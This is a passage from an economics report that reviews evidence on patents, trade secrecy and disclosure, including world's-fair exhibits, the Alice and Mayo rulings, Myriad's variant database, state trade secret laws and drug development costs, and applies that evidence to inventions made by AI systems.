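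In *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (2007), Moser checked whether 6,377 British and 550 American exhibits from that fair were patented. The catalogue entries for British exhibits mention patents, and exhibitors had reason to report them truthfully because a patent helped sales and jurors checked the claims. Moser counted an American exhibit as patented if patent records listed an inventor with the same name and a related, though not necessarily identical, invention, so the American figure may be slightly too high.

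By this count, 89 percent of the British exhibits and 85 percent of the American ones had no patent. The shares that did have one varied enormously by industry:

| Percent of 1851 exhibits with a patent | British, all | British, award winners | American, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing machinery | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Engines | 25 | 39 | 42 |
| Agricultural machinery | 20 | 41 | 37 |
| Food processing | 8 | 10 | 7 |
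| Textiles | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Chemicals | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| All industries | 11 | 16 | 15 |

The cost of patenting does not explain the pattern. In 2000 dollars, a British patent could cost $37,000 and an American one cost $618, yet Americans patented only a little more often than the British, and in the same industries.

Moser explains this by how much of an invention's profit the inventor could keep with a patent or with secrecy. Suppose a patent would secure 60 percent. If secrecy would secure only 20 percent of the profit from a machine, a patent adds another 40 percent, which covers the cost of patenting more easily when the machine is more valuable. If secrecy would secure 80 percent of the profit from a dye, the inventor has no reason to patent it, however valuable the dye or cheap the patent. This fits the table, where awards and low American fees go with much more patenting of machinery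 but make little difference for chemicals.

Individual cases also support the explanation. Thomas Hancock hid his machine for recycling rubber scraps and swore his workers to secrecy, but the secret came out after 12 years and competitors copied the machine almost immediately. Isaac Singer needed 11 days to reverse engineer a rival's sewing machine. European dyers, by contrast, tried for centuries to reproduce the red that Asian dyers got from the madder plant through a secret process of about thirty steps.

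Mosel expects firms to patent their largest inventions when patents are strong, whereas Anton and Yao expect firms to hide them. The award-winning exhibits support Mosel's view, at least for machines that a buyer could take apart. But awards are an imperfect measure of quality. *Going for Gold* (Khan, 2013) found that prize winners at industrial fairs in Massachusetts tended to come from more privileged classes than patentees did, so social position may have influenced the judges there.

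### Countries without patent laws

In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2003), Moser compared countries using 13,876 exhibits from the London fair and 19,076 from the 1876 Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia. Switzerland and Denmark had no patent laws at the time of the first fair, and Switzerland and the Netherlands had none at the time of the second. Switzerland sent the second most exhibits per head to London, and countries without patent laws won more than their share of medals. Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased the amount of innovation.

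Patent laws seem to have changed the direction of innovation. At the London exhibition, one in four exhibits from countries without patents was a scientific instrument, compared with at most one in seven from other countries. The countries without patents also showed less machinery. Inventors elsewhere seldom patented scientific instruments or food-processing inventions, because secrecy protected them well. After the Netherlands abolished patents for political reasons in 1869, food processing rose from 11 to 37 percent of Dutch exhibits.

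The food share could have risen because inventors moved into food or only because they left other fields. If the Dutch had sent 100 exhibits to the first fair and 30 to the second, with 11 foods each time, the share would have risen from 11 to 37 percent without any additional food inventions. The fairs were also in different cities, and a Dutch firm might have sent different goods to Philadelphia than to London.

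The sample of countries is very small, and Switzerland appears in it twice. The Swiss had a long tradition of watchmaking, which may explain part of their strength in instruments. Swiss manufacturers could also freely use inventions that other countries' patents had encouraged. If most countries refuse patents on AI-generated inventions, few countries will be left to borrow from in this way. The fairs are therefore good evidence that a small country could innovate without patents, but much weaker evidence that the whole world could.

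### Do exhibits measure innovation?

Inventors who relied on secrecy had reason to stay away from fairs, but Moser points out that they could show the product of a secret process without showing the process. A Danish firm, for example, sent glazed paper but not the glazing machine. If some secretive inventors still stayed away, the share of British innovations without a patent was even higher than 89 percent.

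The same problem could bias the comparison between countries in the opposite direction. A Swiss engineer with an unpatented machine risked more by showing it than a Swiss optician did, so the fair may understate how much machinery the Swiss invented. Britain reduced this risk in 1851 by giving temporary protection to exhibitors who asked for it.

Domini, in *Exhibitions, patents, and innovation in the early twentieth century*, accepts that the Crystal Palace was an exhibition of innovations but objects to treating later fairs that way. Many of them followed a French model and admitted ordinary crops and furniture, regardless of whether anything about them was new. This matters little for the British figures, but more for results that depend on later fairs. Domini also cites Thomson's study of the 1853 New York fair, where three-fifths of the American exhibitors showed patented products, four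 times the rate Moser found for Americans in London two years earlier. The 550 American exhibits sent to London may have been unusual, so the difference in patenting between industries is a more reliable result than the overall rate.

### When chemicals became easier to analyse

Industries differ in many ways besides how well secrecy works, so Moser studied chemicals, an industry where secrecy became weaker. In the early 1850s chemists could rarely work out how a competitor had made a dye. Better laboratories then cut the time an analysis took from weeks or months to days, and in 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table, which arranged the known elements so that chemists could predict their properties.

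If inventors patent what they cannot hide, they should have begun to patent chemicals. The share of American chemical exhibits with a patent did rise:

| Fair | American chemical exhibits | Percent with a patent |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1851 | 32 | 0 |
| Philadelphia, 1876 | 139 | 2.2 |
| Chicago, 1893 | 63 | 16 |
| San Francisco, 1915 | 90 | 18 |

*Innovation without Patents* (2012) extends Moser's data to more than 8,000 exhibits. It uses difference-in-differences to compare chemicals with other inventions, and also finds a significant shift towards patenting in chemicals. A rise of 18 percentage points is large for an industry that started at zero, but it took more than 40 years from the publication of the periodic table, and 82 percent of the chemicals at the last fair still had no patent.

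The counts are small, since 16 percent of 63 exhibits is about ten. Companies also grew from 15 percent of American chemical exhibitors in 1851 to 85 percent in 1915. Moser worries that this shift hides some patents, because a company might exhibit something that an employee had patented. The shift could also explain part of the increase in patenting, if companies were more used to dealing with patent lawyers than individuals were.

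The periodic table probably mattered less than the timing suggests. Two German chemists synthesised a key component of madder red in 1869, the year Mendeleev published, so analysis was already improving without the table. Better chemistry may also have made patents stronger. When Adolf Baeyer patented a material for making artificial indigo in 1881, he could specify the dye's exact structure, and a precisely defined molecule is easier to defend in court than a recipe. Inventors may have turned to patents partly because patents had improved, and these data cannot separate that effect from the effect of weaker secrecy.

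In *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?* (2010), Moser found that chemical innovation in the United States became less geographically concentrated after patenting rose. Published patents may have let people build on inventions made far away. If so, a return to secrecy would mostly harm firms outside the established centres.

AI may make inventions in other industries harder to keep secret, as analytical chemistry did with dyes. The chemists could respond by patenting their dyes, but a company that lets AI do its inventing may not be able to patent the results.

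### Software after *Alice*

Alice Corporation owned patents on a computerised way to reduce the risk that one side of a financial deal fails to pay. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this was an abstract idea and that carrying out a known idea on a computer does not make it patentable. The ruling weakened patents that software and finance companies already held and any they might apply for later. Within three years, patent examiners had cited it in rejecting more than 33,000 applications filed before the decision.

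Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, studied how *Alice* affected American public companies. To identify which existing patents had become doubtful, they trained a language model on applications that examiners had rejected because of *Alice* and on similar ones that the patent office had granted, then used it to score 642,678 older patents. The model classified 17 percent of them as likely to fail in court. It correctly classified about 80 percent of the applications that were not in its training data.

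A company's exposure to the ruling was the value of its patents, weighted by their chance of failing and divided by the company's sales. Acikalin and colleagues then compared 2011–2013 with 2015–2017 for 1,020 affected companies and 2,382 of their competitors, and counted a company as large if it had more assets than the typical competitor. The changes below are for an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ:

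| Change after *Alice* | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patents relative to sales | −51% | −68% |
| Research spending relative to sales | no significant change | +93% |
| Operating profit relative to sales | no significant change | −31 percentage points |
| Market value relative to book value | no significant change | −13% |
| Mentions of non-disclosure agreements | no significant change | +46% |

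Large companies gained in other ways. Their sales grew faster, and competitors and patent trolls (firms that own patents mainly to sue over them) sued them less often. They also spent about 19 percent less, relative to sales, on buying companies with patents. Acikalin and colleagues suggest that a large company had less reason to buy a small one whose technology it could now copy. These findings support the prediction that firms that sell their inventions, or sell themselves, need patents more than firms that use their own inventions.

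The rise in research by small companies contradicts the simple prediction that weaker patents mean less research. Acikalin and colleagues think these companies were trying to replace what they had lost and escape competition from new rivals. Venture capital for start-ups with similar products roughly doubled relative to the small companies' sales, so competition had increased. Extra spending that only maintains a company's position doesn't benefit the company, though it may benefit its customers.

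The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Research spending is measured as a share of the previous year's sales, so the share can rise because sales fell. If a company spends $2 million on research every year and its sales fall from $10 million to $8 million, the share rises from 20 to 25 percent with no additional research. Research is also an expense, so some of the fall in operating profit may come from the extra research. When Acikalin and colleagues valued patents by how often later patents cited them, instead of by stock market reactions, they found a 56 percent increase in research and a 19-point fall in operating profit. The effects disappeared when the researchers assigned exposure scores to companies at random, which makes it less likely that the method produced them.

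The increase in mentions of non-disclosure agreements is the most direct measure of a move to secrecy in any of these cases. But it counts paragraphs in companies' annual reports, and a company that has always used such agreements may start to mention them once it can no longer reassure investors with patents. Mentions of non-compete agreements did not increase significantly. Large companies halved their patenting without mentioning secrecy any more often, perhaps because they had never depended on those patents or already kept the technology secret.

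After *Alice*, as with AI, owners did not know which of their patents would survive. But the Court was removing patents on ideas it considered old, while a rule about human inventors would also remove patents on new and valuable ideas. Software companies also kept the copyright in their code after 2014, but they may not have copyright in code that AI writes. Both differences suggest that losing protection for AI output could do more damage than *Alice* did. The study covers only public companies, so it can't show how many start-ups closed or never began.

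### Diagnostic tests after *Mayo*

In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected patents on a method that used the level of a drug's breakdown products in a patient's body to judge whether the dose was right. The Court held that the relationship between that level and the right dose was a law of nature, and that the patents added too little to it. Lower courts then rejected patents on other diagnostic methods, including a major advance in prenatal testing that needs only a sample of the mother's blood. Because these inventions were new and useful but were still refused protection, *Mayo* resembles a rule against AI inventors more closely than *Alice* does.

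Supporters of broader patents say that investment in diagnostics fell as a result. *Patent Eligibility and Diagnostic Testing* (2022), a report from the think tank R Street, disputes this but cites a survey in which venture capital investors said they had become less willing to invest, especially in drugs, biotechnology and medical devices. *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies that found that venture capital for molecular diagnostics, which include genetic tests, fell relative to other fields.

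Comparing diagnostics with other fields cannot separate the effect of the ruling from the effects of several other changes that hit only diagnostics at the same time. Cook-Deegan and colleagues report that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $12 million to $1,200 between 2006 and 2015, and the two-gene tests that companies had built their businesses on began to look obsolete. Until 2012, insurers paid laboratories according to how many pieces of DNA they analysed. From January 2013 they paid a set amount for each gene or disease, which took away much of the laboratories' control over prices. In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use. Later, the collapse of Theranos, a blood-testing company that had raised large sums, made other investors wary of the field.

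According to the legal scholar Rachel Sachs, within five years the FDA made diagnostic tests more expensive to develop, Congress cut what a successful test could earn, and the courts made patents harder to get and enforce. A difference-in-differences estimate that starts in 2012 attributes much of the effect of all three changes to *Mayo*. Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing diagnostic companies that depended heavily on the affected patents with those that did not but faced the same insurers and regulators.

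Venture capital may also be the wrong thing to measure. R Street's *Study Claims Diagnostics Innovation Isn’t Tied To Investments* reports that laboratories had developed the vast majority of the tests it examined and ran them in-house. Commercially sold tests need FDA clearance, which costs around $24 million, but in-house tests do not, so a hospital can introduce one without outside investors.

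Cook-Deegan and colleagues report that the number of genetic tests on the American market grew from more than 74,000 in 2018 to 175,000 by the time they wrote. Most of the growth came from established companies and university and hospital laboratories. These counts don't measure quality, and many of the tests were probably variations on one another, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of innovation.

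*Molecular Diagnostic Patenting After Mayo v. Prometheus* (Chien and colleagues, 2025) found that patents became harder to get and applicants narrowed their claims, but total patenting did not decline. It found some evidence of a decline among small American firms compared with a control group. Together with the venture capital figures, this suggests that *Mayo* hurt start-ups that needed patents to raise money, while larger organisations carried on. Acikalin and colleagues found the same division between small and large firms in software.

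### Myriad's private database

Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. By 1998 it had driven its commercial competitors out of the American market for BRCA tests with warning letters and two lawsuits. In June 2013 the Supreme Court held that nobody can patent DNA whose sequence occurs in nature, even after isolating it. By noon that day two other companies had announced that they would offer the tests.

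Myriad still had data its competitors lacked, because it had spent years privately recording what happened to people with rare variants in these genes. Many people have such a variant, and a laboratory cannot tell whether it is dangerous without this kind of data. According to *Our Shared Code*, an article about the ruling, Myriad claimed that 3 percent of its tests gave an unclear result, compared with about 20 percent at most European laboratories. *Big Data Sharing* reports that some professionals estimate interpreting a genome costs ten times as much as sequencing it, so the database may well have been worth more than the ability to run the test.

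Myriad stopped contributing its data to public databases in late 2004, more than four years before the lawsuit against its patents began and almost nine years before it lost the case, so losing the patents does not explain why it stopped. The Independent's *Genetic profiteering* says that the company first stopped because of problems with data formats and adopted a deliberate policy of secrecy in 2005. According to *Choosing a BRCA Genetic Testing Laboratory*, Myriad's scientists and executives said that the company stopped because the public databases contained too many errors to be safe.

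Myriad therefore chose secrecy while its patents were still strong. *Variants of uncertain significance in BRCA* explains that the patents helped create the secret database, because they gave Myriad the vast majority of American BRCA tests and the patient data that came with them. Myriad later saw the database as a replacement for the patents. Medtech Insight's *Myriad Wields Proprietary Database To Protect Testing Market* reports that the company's president planned to use it against cheaper competitors if the patents expired or a court overturned them. After the ruling, Myriad kept refusing researchers' requests to share the database, according to Scientific American's *Myriad Genetics Embroiled in Breast-Cancer Data Fight*.

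Robert Cook-Deegan, lead author of *Sorry you asked?*, said in 2013 that trade secrets "don't expire like patents do". This trade secret could still lose value, because every patient who goes to a competitor adds to what the competitor knows. By May 2022, 43 companies offered 211 tests that cover hereditary breast cancer, and laboratories had built public databases of variants.

A company that can't patent what its AI system invents could not copy Myriad's approach from the start, because Myriad had the market to itself for about 15 years while it gathered its data. Such a company has to gather data while competitors do the same, unless its invention is a process it can hide.

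### Losing a subject and losing an inventor

In all these cases the law excluded certain subjects from patents. A Swiss engineer could not patent a loom at home, and after *Alice* an American bank could not patent a familiar way of settling trades, no matter who had thought of it. With AI, protection depends on how someone made the invention. The company with the turbine coating can regain its patent by giving an engineer a larger part in the work, or try to keep it by not disclosing the software's role.

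A firm can also keep human researchers working on the coating and use AI for the furnace schedule. Patent law would then influence whether people or AI do the inventing in each field, and the mix of inventions might change less than it did in Switzerland.

Unlike a rule about what can be patented, a rule about who counts as an inventor can put one company at a disadvantage to another. After *Myriad*, every laboratory could test the same genes. But if one company's AI system designs a coating, a competitor whose human inventor designed the same coating may be able to patent it.

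It is also harder to tell whom a rule about inventors affects. Acikalin and colleagues could estimate from a patent's text whether *Alice* threatened it. But the text seldom describes how the inventor arrived at the invention, so investors cannot easily tell which patents the use of AI might have undermined. They may discount all patents in a field that uses AI heavily, including those on entirely human work. Researchers would struggle to find an unaffected comparison group for the same reason, and would probably need companies' internal records.

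## What happened where trade secret law became stronger or patents revealed more

Firms can also move towards secrecy when the law begins to protect trade secrets better, even if patents have not weakened. Most American states strengthened this protection at different times after 1980. In 2000 a federal reform changed patenting instead, by making applications public sooner. Firms could still patent their inventions after these changes, which economists have used to measure which inventions firms hide, how much research they do, and what other inventors lose.

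### One law, adopted state by state

American trade secret law used to consist mostly of court decisions, which differed between states, and some states had hardly any such decisions. In 1979 a national commission that drafts model laws published the Uniform Trade Secrets Act and recommended that every state adopt it. By 2018 all except New York and North Carolina had done so.

The Act made secrets easier to defend. Owners no longer had to show that they used the information continuously in their business, and they could sue someone who had improperly acquired a secret but not yet used it. Virginia raised its limit on punitive damages from half the actual damages to twice the actual damages. The economist Ivan Png scored each state's law from 0 to 1 by averaging six such features. Adopting the Act raised a state's score by 0.42 on average, but slightly lowered the scores of Arkansas and Pennsylvania,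 where the courts had already protected secrets well.

Because states adopted the Act in different years, researchers can use a difference-in-differences comparison. Illinois adopted it in 1988 and Ohio in 1994, for example, so researchers can compare firms in the two states during the years in between. The comparison would be unfair if states adopted the Act because of what local inventors were doing. Png found that neither a state's mix of industries nor its patenting predicted when it would adopt the Act, and cited anecdotes of legislatures passing it for "whimsical" reasons.

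### Fewer patents and slightly more research

In *Secrecy and Patents*, Png followed 793 public companies from 1984 to 1999. Many had laboratories in several states, so Png averaged those states' scores, weighted by how many laboratories the company had in each. One year after the average change in the law, companies applied for an estimated 38.6 percent fewer patents than they otherwise would have. The estimated fall was 33 percent after two years, 25 percent after three, 13 percent after four and 6 percent after five. Png's explanation is that companies can switch to secrecy quickly but need longer to develop and patent the extra products that Png's model predicts.

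The 38.6 percent figure is very uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 1 to 62 percent, and the estimates for later years could be due to chance. The figure also depends on a statistical correction. Because something else might have influenced both adoption and patenting, Png used only the variation in adoption that could be predicted from states' adoption of three unrelated model laws, on the definition of death, the registration of federal liens, and debtors who move money out of their creditors' reach. Without this correction, the estimated fall is 6.9 percent, which is not statistically significant. The correction may remove a bias, but it also gives more weight to companies in states such as Illinois that adopted several model laws at about the same time.

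The effect differed greatly between industries. Patenting fell by an estimated 88 percent among makers of electronic components, including semiconductors, and by 65 percent among makers of general industrial machinery. It rose by 26 percent among pharmaceutical companies, although that estimate is based on only 28 companies. Png suggests that drug companies had few product inventions they could keep secret, so the Act mainly encouraged them to bring out more products.

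The fall was also about 70 percent among companies in states reluctant to enforce non-compete contracts, and only 1 percent among the others. A company that can stop its engineers from joining a competitor already has a way to keep its secrets, so a stronger trade secret law adds less protection.

Fewer patents need not mean less innovation. In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) found that between 1979 and 1998, larger companies and companies in high-technology industries spent more on research after trade secret law became stronger. Spending rose 3.2 percent at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1 percent at the average maker of computers and office equipment. It did not change significantly in soaps and cleaners or in industrial machinery. Machinery makers therefore seem to have moved inventions from patents to secrecy without doing more research, though the studies of patents and of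 research spending cover somewhat different years and group industries slightly differently.

### Why the investment results do not carry over to AI

Stronger trade secret protection and weaker patents both push firms towards secrecy, but the first raises what research earns and the second lowers it. A rule that denies patents to AI-generated inventions does nothing to improve the protection of secrets, so Png's spending figures are not evidence that firms will keep investing if they have to hide what their AI systems invent.

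The earlier calculation for an invention that earns $1 million a year makes the difference clear. Suppose either that a stronger trade secret law cuts the yearly rate at which secrets leak from 5 to 3 percent for a process and from 50 to 40 percent for a product, or that doubts about inventorship cut a patent's chance of holding up from 80 to 30 percent:

| | Before | Stronger trade secret law | Weaker patents |
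|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Patent, $10.1 million | Secret, $12.5 million | Secret, $10.0 million |
| Product | Patent, $10.1 million | Patent, $10.1 million | Patent, $3.8 million |

The firm stops patenting the process whether trade secret law gets stronger or patents get weaker, so the number of patents would be the same in both cases. But a process that costs $11 million to develop becomes worth funding only under the stronger trade secret law. The product gains nothing from that law and loses most of its value when patents weaken.

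The pharmaceutical companies in Png's study kept their patents and gained better protection for the information surrounding them. Their 3.2 percent increase in research doesn't show what they would do if they lost the patents, and may even have depended on having them. The studies are more useful for showing which inventions firms keep secret when they have the choice.

### Which patents disappeared

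Png counted patents without examining what they covered. If the usual account of secrecy is right, the missing patents should mostly cover processes like the furnace schedule rather than products like the coating. Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, tested this on 1.45 million American patents filed from 1976 to 2008. They used only patents whose American inventors and owners were all in one state, so they knew which state's law applied.

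Ganglmair and Reimers sorted the patents with software that analyzes the claims. A process claim usually opens with a word such as "method" and lists steps, which begin with verbs like heating, holding and cooling. A product claim opens with a word such as "apparatus" and lists parts. The software checks both the opening and the grammar of the list. The researchers counted a patent as a process patent if at least one of its independent claims, meaning those that stand on their own, described a process or defined a product by how it is made. A single patent on both the coating and the schedule is therefore a process patent, which suits the question because the company has disclosed its production method. About 47 percent of the patents met the definition.

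On average, after a state adopted the Act, process patents fell by about 5.0 percent and product patents by about 0.6 percent, compared with patents in the same technology class elsewhere. The fall in product patents is too small to distinguish from zero. A statistical method better suited to small counts gives larger falls of roughly 10 percent for process patents and 3 percent for product patents.

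The timing also supports the explanation. Patenting did not change systematically in the years just before a state adopted the Act, and declined steadily afterwards. When Ganglmair and Reimers treated each state as if it had adopted the Act one to four years earlier than it did, they found no effect on the share of process patents.

These falls are far smaller than Png's 38.6 percent and closer to Png's uncorrected 6.9 percent. Unlike Png, Ganglmair and Reimers included individuals and small firms, but that difference does not explain the gap. They found the strongest shift away from process patents among small applicants, whereas Png's estimates, though imprecise, suggest that patenting fell more at large companies.

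The studies also differ on which industries were most affected. Ganglmair and Reimers found the shift in chemicals, pharmaceuticals and materials, where a product typically contains few patented inventions, and almost none in electronics, telecommunications and machine tools. Png found the largest fall in electronics. Both could be right, at least for medicines, because a drug company may patent more molecules while keeping more of its manufacturing methods secret.

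The Act made secret processes more rewarding, so the missing process patents probably reflect inventions kept secret rather than a lack of invention. The result is therefore good evidence that firms see production methods as the part of their technology they can most easily withdraw from the patent system. If patents on AI-designed processes become doubtful, firms will probably stop patenting production methods first, and the size of the shift would depend on how doubtful the patents become.

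### When courts kept employees from leaving

In 1994 William Redmond, who managed sports drinks at PepsiCo, accepted a job at Quaker, a competitor. Redmond had no non-compete contract with PepsiCo and had promised Quaker not to reveal anyone else's secrets. PepsiCo sued anyway, and the court kept Redmond out of the new job until May 1995. It reasoned that he could not make decisions about Quaker's drinks without relying on his knowledge of PepsiCo's plans for prices, packaging and distribution. Lawyers call this reasoning the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Courts in several other states, including New York, Washington and Utah, accepted it in the following years, while courts elsewhere rejected it.

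Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, followed 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003. They counted each inventor's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Two to four years after a state accepted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, this measure had fallen by 4 to 6 percent relative to that of inventors in other states. In Illinois, where the PepsiCo case arose, it fell by about 7 percent compared with nearby Midwestern states. Rulings against the doctrine had no significant effect, as one would expect if they left the law unchanged.

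Contigiani and colleagues think the doctrine weakened inventors' own incentives. An engineer with impressive patents can attract offers from competitors and use them to bargain for a raise. If a court can block a move to a competitor, good patents help the engineer less, so the engineer may put less effort into them or work on inventions that would impress employers in other industries. Consistent with this, inventors' patents became more general after courts adopted the doctrine, meaning that patents in a wider range of fields cited them. The researchers also tested another explanation, that engineers who cannot move stop carrying ideas between firms. Inventors' combinations of technologies were no less novel than before, which counts against that explanation.

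The study measures only patents, so it cannot distinguish inventions that firms kept secret from inventions that were never made. To separate the two, Contigiani and colleagues looked at fields such as chemicals, where a product typically has few patents and a firm should be reluctant to give one up. Patents filed in those fields after the doctrine arrived received fewer citations, and the researchers conclude that a switch to secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. But Ganglmair and Reimers later found firms withdrawing processes from patents in much the same fields. The remaining patents could also be more general because firms hid specialised methods and kept patenting widely useful ones. Secrecy therefore probably accounts for an unknown part of the 4 to 6 percent. *Secrecy and Patents* reports that other studies of the doctrine found either more or less patenting, depending on the sample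 and on how the researchers classified the law.

Even taken at face value, the result is compatible with Png's. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act punishes people who take information, whereas the doctrine restricts people who have taken nothing. Ganglmair and Reimers cite a study in which the Act had no significant effect on inventors' moves between employers. A company may spend more on research when its secrets are safer, while its engineers may try less hard if they cannot leave. The outcomes also differ, since Png measured what companies spent and Contigiani and colleagues measured what inventors patented.

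The career effect might appear in AI-assisted work even without court orders, because an engineer whose best work is a secret schedule has no patent to show another employer. Companies that depend more on secrecy will also have more reason to ask courts to keep engineers from leaving.

### When applications became public sooner

Before November 2000, the American patent office kept applications confidential until it granted a patent, and it did not publish the ones it refused. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, it now publishes most applications 18 months after filing, whether or not it later grants a patent. Because about half of applications never lead to a patent, many firms now disclose an invention without getting a patent for it.

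Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the reform made American patents public about a year and a half earlier. They compared each American patent with its European "twin", a patent on the same invention in Europe, where early publication was already the rule. After the reform, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner relative to the twins. Very similar patents came to overlap less, while patents in more distant but related areas overlapped more, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. These results suggest that inventors learned earlier what others were doing, borrowed from it, and wasted less effort repeating it. The reform most affected firms whose patents had been slow to be granted, and an earlier version of the study found that research spending rose by 4 percent at firms where this delay was one standard deviation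 longer than usual.

Two other studies support the finding that knowledge spread faster. *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (Baruffaldi and Simeth, 2020) also found more citations, but the citing inventors were as geographically concentrated as before. *Language barriers and the speed of knowledge diffusion* (Higham and Nagaoka, 2022) found that the reform sped up the use of Japanese technology by American inventors relative to Japanese inventors, presumably because an English description appeared sooner. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, since lawyers and examiners add some of them.

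Earlier publication also told competitors what each firm was working on, and that may have made competition weaker. Boot and Vladimirov compared public companies in industries where patents had taken longer to be granted with companies in faster industries, from 1996 to 2005. Before the reform, the typical wait was a little over two years. Their estimates imply that when an industry's wait was 10 percent longer, or about 11 weeks, the reform had these additional effects:

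- Companies mentioned cooperation about 1.5 percent more often in their annual reports.
- Their markups, meaning sales divided by the direct cost of what they sold, rose by about 3.5 percent.
- Their operating margins rose by about 8 percent.
- Later patents cited their new patents about 7 percent less.

Companies can cooperate in Boot and Vladimirov's sense without making an agreement. If a company can read that a competitor is improving one kind of coating, it can work on another and avoid a price war. That benefits both companies, but their customers may pay more. The measure of cooperation is crude because it is based on annual reports, which use standard phrases. The finding that margins rose does not depend on this measure.

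The fall in citations can be consistent with Hegde and colleagues' findings because the two studies compare different things. Suppose breakthrough patents receive 20 citations each and routine ones 5, and firms file equal numbers of both, for an average of 12.5. If the reform adds 10 percent to every patent's citations but the share of breakthroughs falls to 30 percent, the average drops to about 10.5. Hegde and colleagues saw the 10 percent rise because they held the invention fixed, while Boot and Vladimirov saw the change in what firms chose to patent. Other measures of how far a patent breaks with earlier technology also fell.

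On average, the reform changed neither the number of patents nor companies' emphasis on secrecy, but its effects differed across industries. Boot and Vladimirov divided industries into thirds by how much the stock market had valued their earlier patents. In the top third, a 10 percent longer wait was associated with about 4 percent more patents after the reform and less emphasis on secrecy. In the middle third, it was associated with about 2 percent fewer patents and more emphasis on secrecy. Their model predicts this pattern because companies with moderately promising breakthrough projects gain most from staying out of comfortable cooperation. But they measured secrecy by how often annual reports mention trade secrets relative to patents, and the measure rose in the middle third mainly because reports mentioned patents less. The result is therefore better evidence that these companies moved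 away from patents than that they kept more secret.

### What later inventors lose

Some of the models described earlier imply that secrecy harms later inventors. Ganglmair and Reimers could not observe secret inventions, so they used a simulation to explore this loss. Each invention has a visibility φ between 0 (nobody can see how it works) and 1 (everyone can). Visible inventions suit patents, because the owner can tell who is copying, and invisible ones suit secrecy. If τ is the chance that the law protects a secret and a patent carries a 10 percent bonus from benefits such as licensing, the inventor patents when:

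φ ≥ τ / (1.1 + τ)

In the simulation, visibility is spread evenly from 0 to 0.75 for processes and from 0.25 to 1 for products. At τ = 0.4 the threshold is 0.27, and inventors hide 36 percent of existing processes and 2 percent of existing products. At τ = 0.8 the threshold is 0.42, and they hide 56 percent of existing processes and 23 percent of existing products.

In the simulation, other firms can build on a patented invention with a probability of two-thirds, because they can read how it works but may fail to get a licence. They can build on a secret one with a probability equal to its visibility. For a furnace schedule with a visibility of 0.2, secrecy therefore cuts the chance from 67 to 20 percent. Stronger trade secret protection also prompts some inventions that nobody would otherwise have made, and other firms can sometimes build on those, but this makes up for only part of the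 loss. The net harm to follow-on innovation is greater for processes than for products.

Moderate protection for secrets still raises total welfare in the simulation, because it leads firms to do research they would not otherwise do, while very strong protection lowers it. The best level of protection rises with the cost of research. If research costs nothing, stronger protection only does harm, since firms would make all the inventions anyway. By that logic, governments should be wary of strengthening trade secret law to compensate firms for lost patents on inventions that AI has made very cheap to develop. However, the simulation uses assumed numbers, including that a follow-on invention is worth 3.5 times as much as the original on average. Ganglmair and Reimers leave open whether the extra inventions outweigh the lost disclosure in reality.

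Measurements from actual cases mostly show that secrecy slows later work. During the Second World War, the US government ordered some patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. According to Ganglmair and Reimers, Daniel Gross found that these technologies reached product markets more slowly and that later patents cited them less, and further research confirmed this. Because the government imposed the secrecy, the result does not simply reflect the kind of invention that firms prefer to hide. But the government chose inventions with military uses, which may have had fewer civilian applications anyway.

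The human genome offers a comparison between restricted data and patents. Around 2000, the company Celera was sequencing human genes in competition with a public project. It sold access to its data under contracts that forbade customers to pass them on. Celera's protection for each gene ended when the public project released its own sequence of that gene, which it had done for all of them by 2003. The economist Heidi Williams found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research on the genes, and that the reduction persisted after the data became free. Ganglmair and Reimers's summary of her work puts the reduction at 20 to 40 percent.

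Williams and Bhaven Sampat then compared genes whose patent applications succeeded with genes whose applications failed. On average, gene patents had no large effect on later research or product development. Organisations other than the patent owner did most of the later research on patented genes, so the patents had not kept others out.

One plausible reason for the difference is that anyone could read a gene sequence in a patent, whereas Celera's customers had to accept its contract before they could use the data. Another may be that patent owners seldom sue academic researchers, while a contract binds everyone who signs it. Celera's data were also less secret than a furnace schedule. Researchers knew that the data existed and where to ask for them, and the restrictions lasted only a couple of years.

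## Medicines: how exclusivity affects which drugs are developed

Gene patents may have done little to slow research, but a company that knows which gene matters is still many years from a medicine. It has to find a molecule that acts on the disease and test it on patients before it earns anything. In economists' surveys of managers, drug companies are among those that say they need patents most. Researchers can check these answers against what the companies do, because trial registries and commercial databases record abandoned drugs as well as finished ones.

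### What a copier can skip

A drug company cannot keep the molecule in a pill secret, and it must describe the molecule to regulators before selling the drug. Finding the molecule also costs much less than testing it and getting it approved. *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (Gaessler and Wagner, 2019) cites a 2009 European Commission inquiry, which found that research-based drug companies spent 1.5 percent of their revenue on basic research, including the search for new molecules, and 15.5 percent on trials, tests and approval. An AI system that found molecules at no cost would therefore save a company at most about 9 percent of this spending.

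AI could save much more by finding molecules that fail less often. If a company spends $100 million testing each candidate and one in ten succeeds, it spends an average of $1 billion per approved drug. If one in five succeeds, that falls to $500 million.

Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug, published between 2006 and 2016, range from $500 million to $2.6 billion. The highest includes the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Development from discovery to approval took between 8.6 and 11.5 years on average. These figures predate today's AI systems, but a company still has to wait to see how a drug affects patients.

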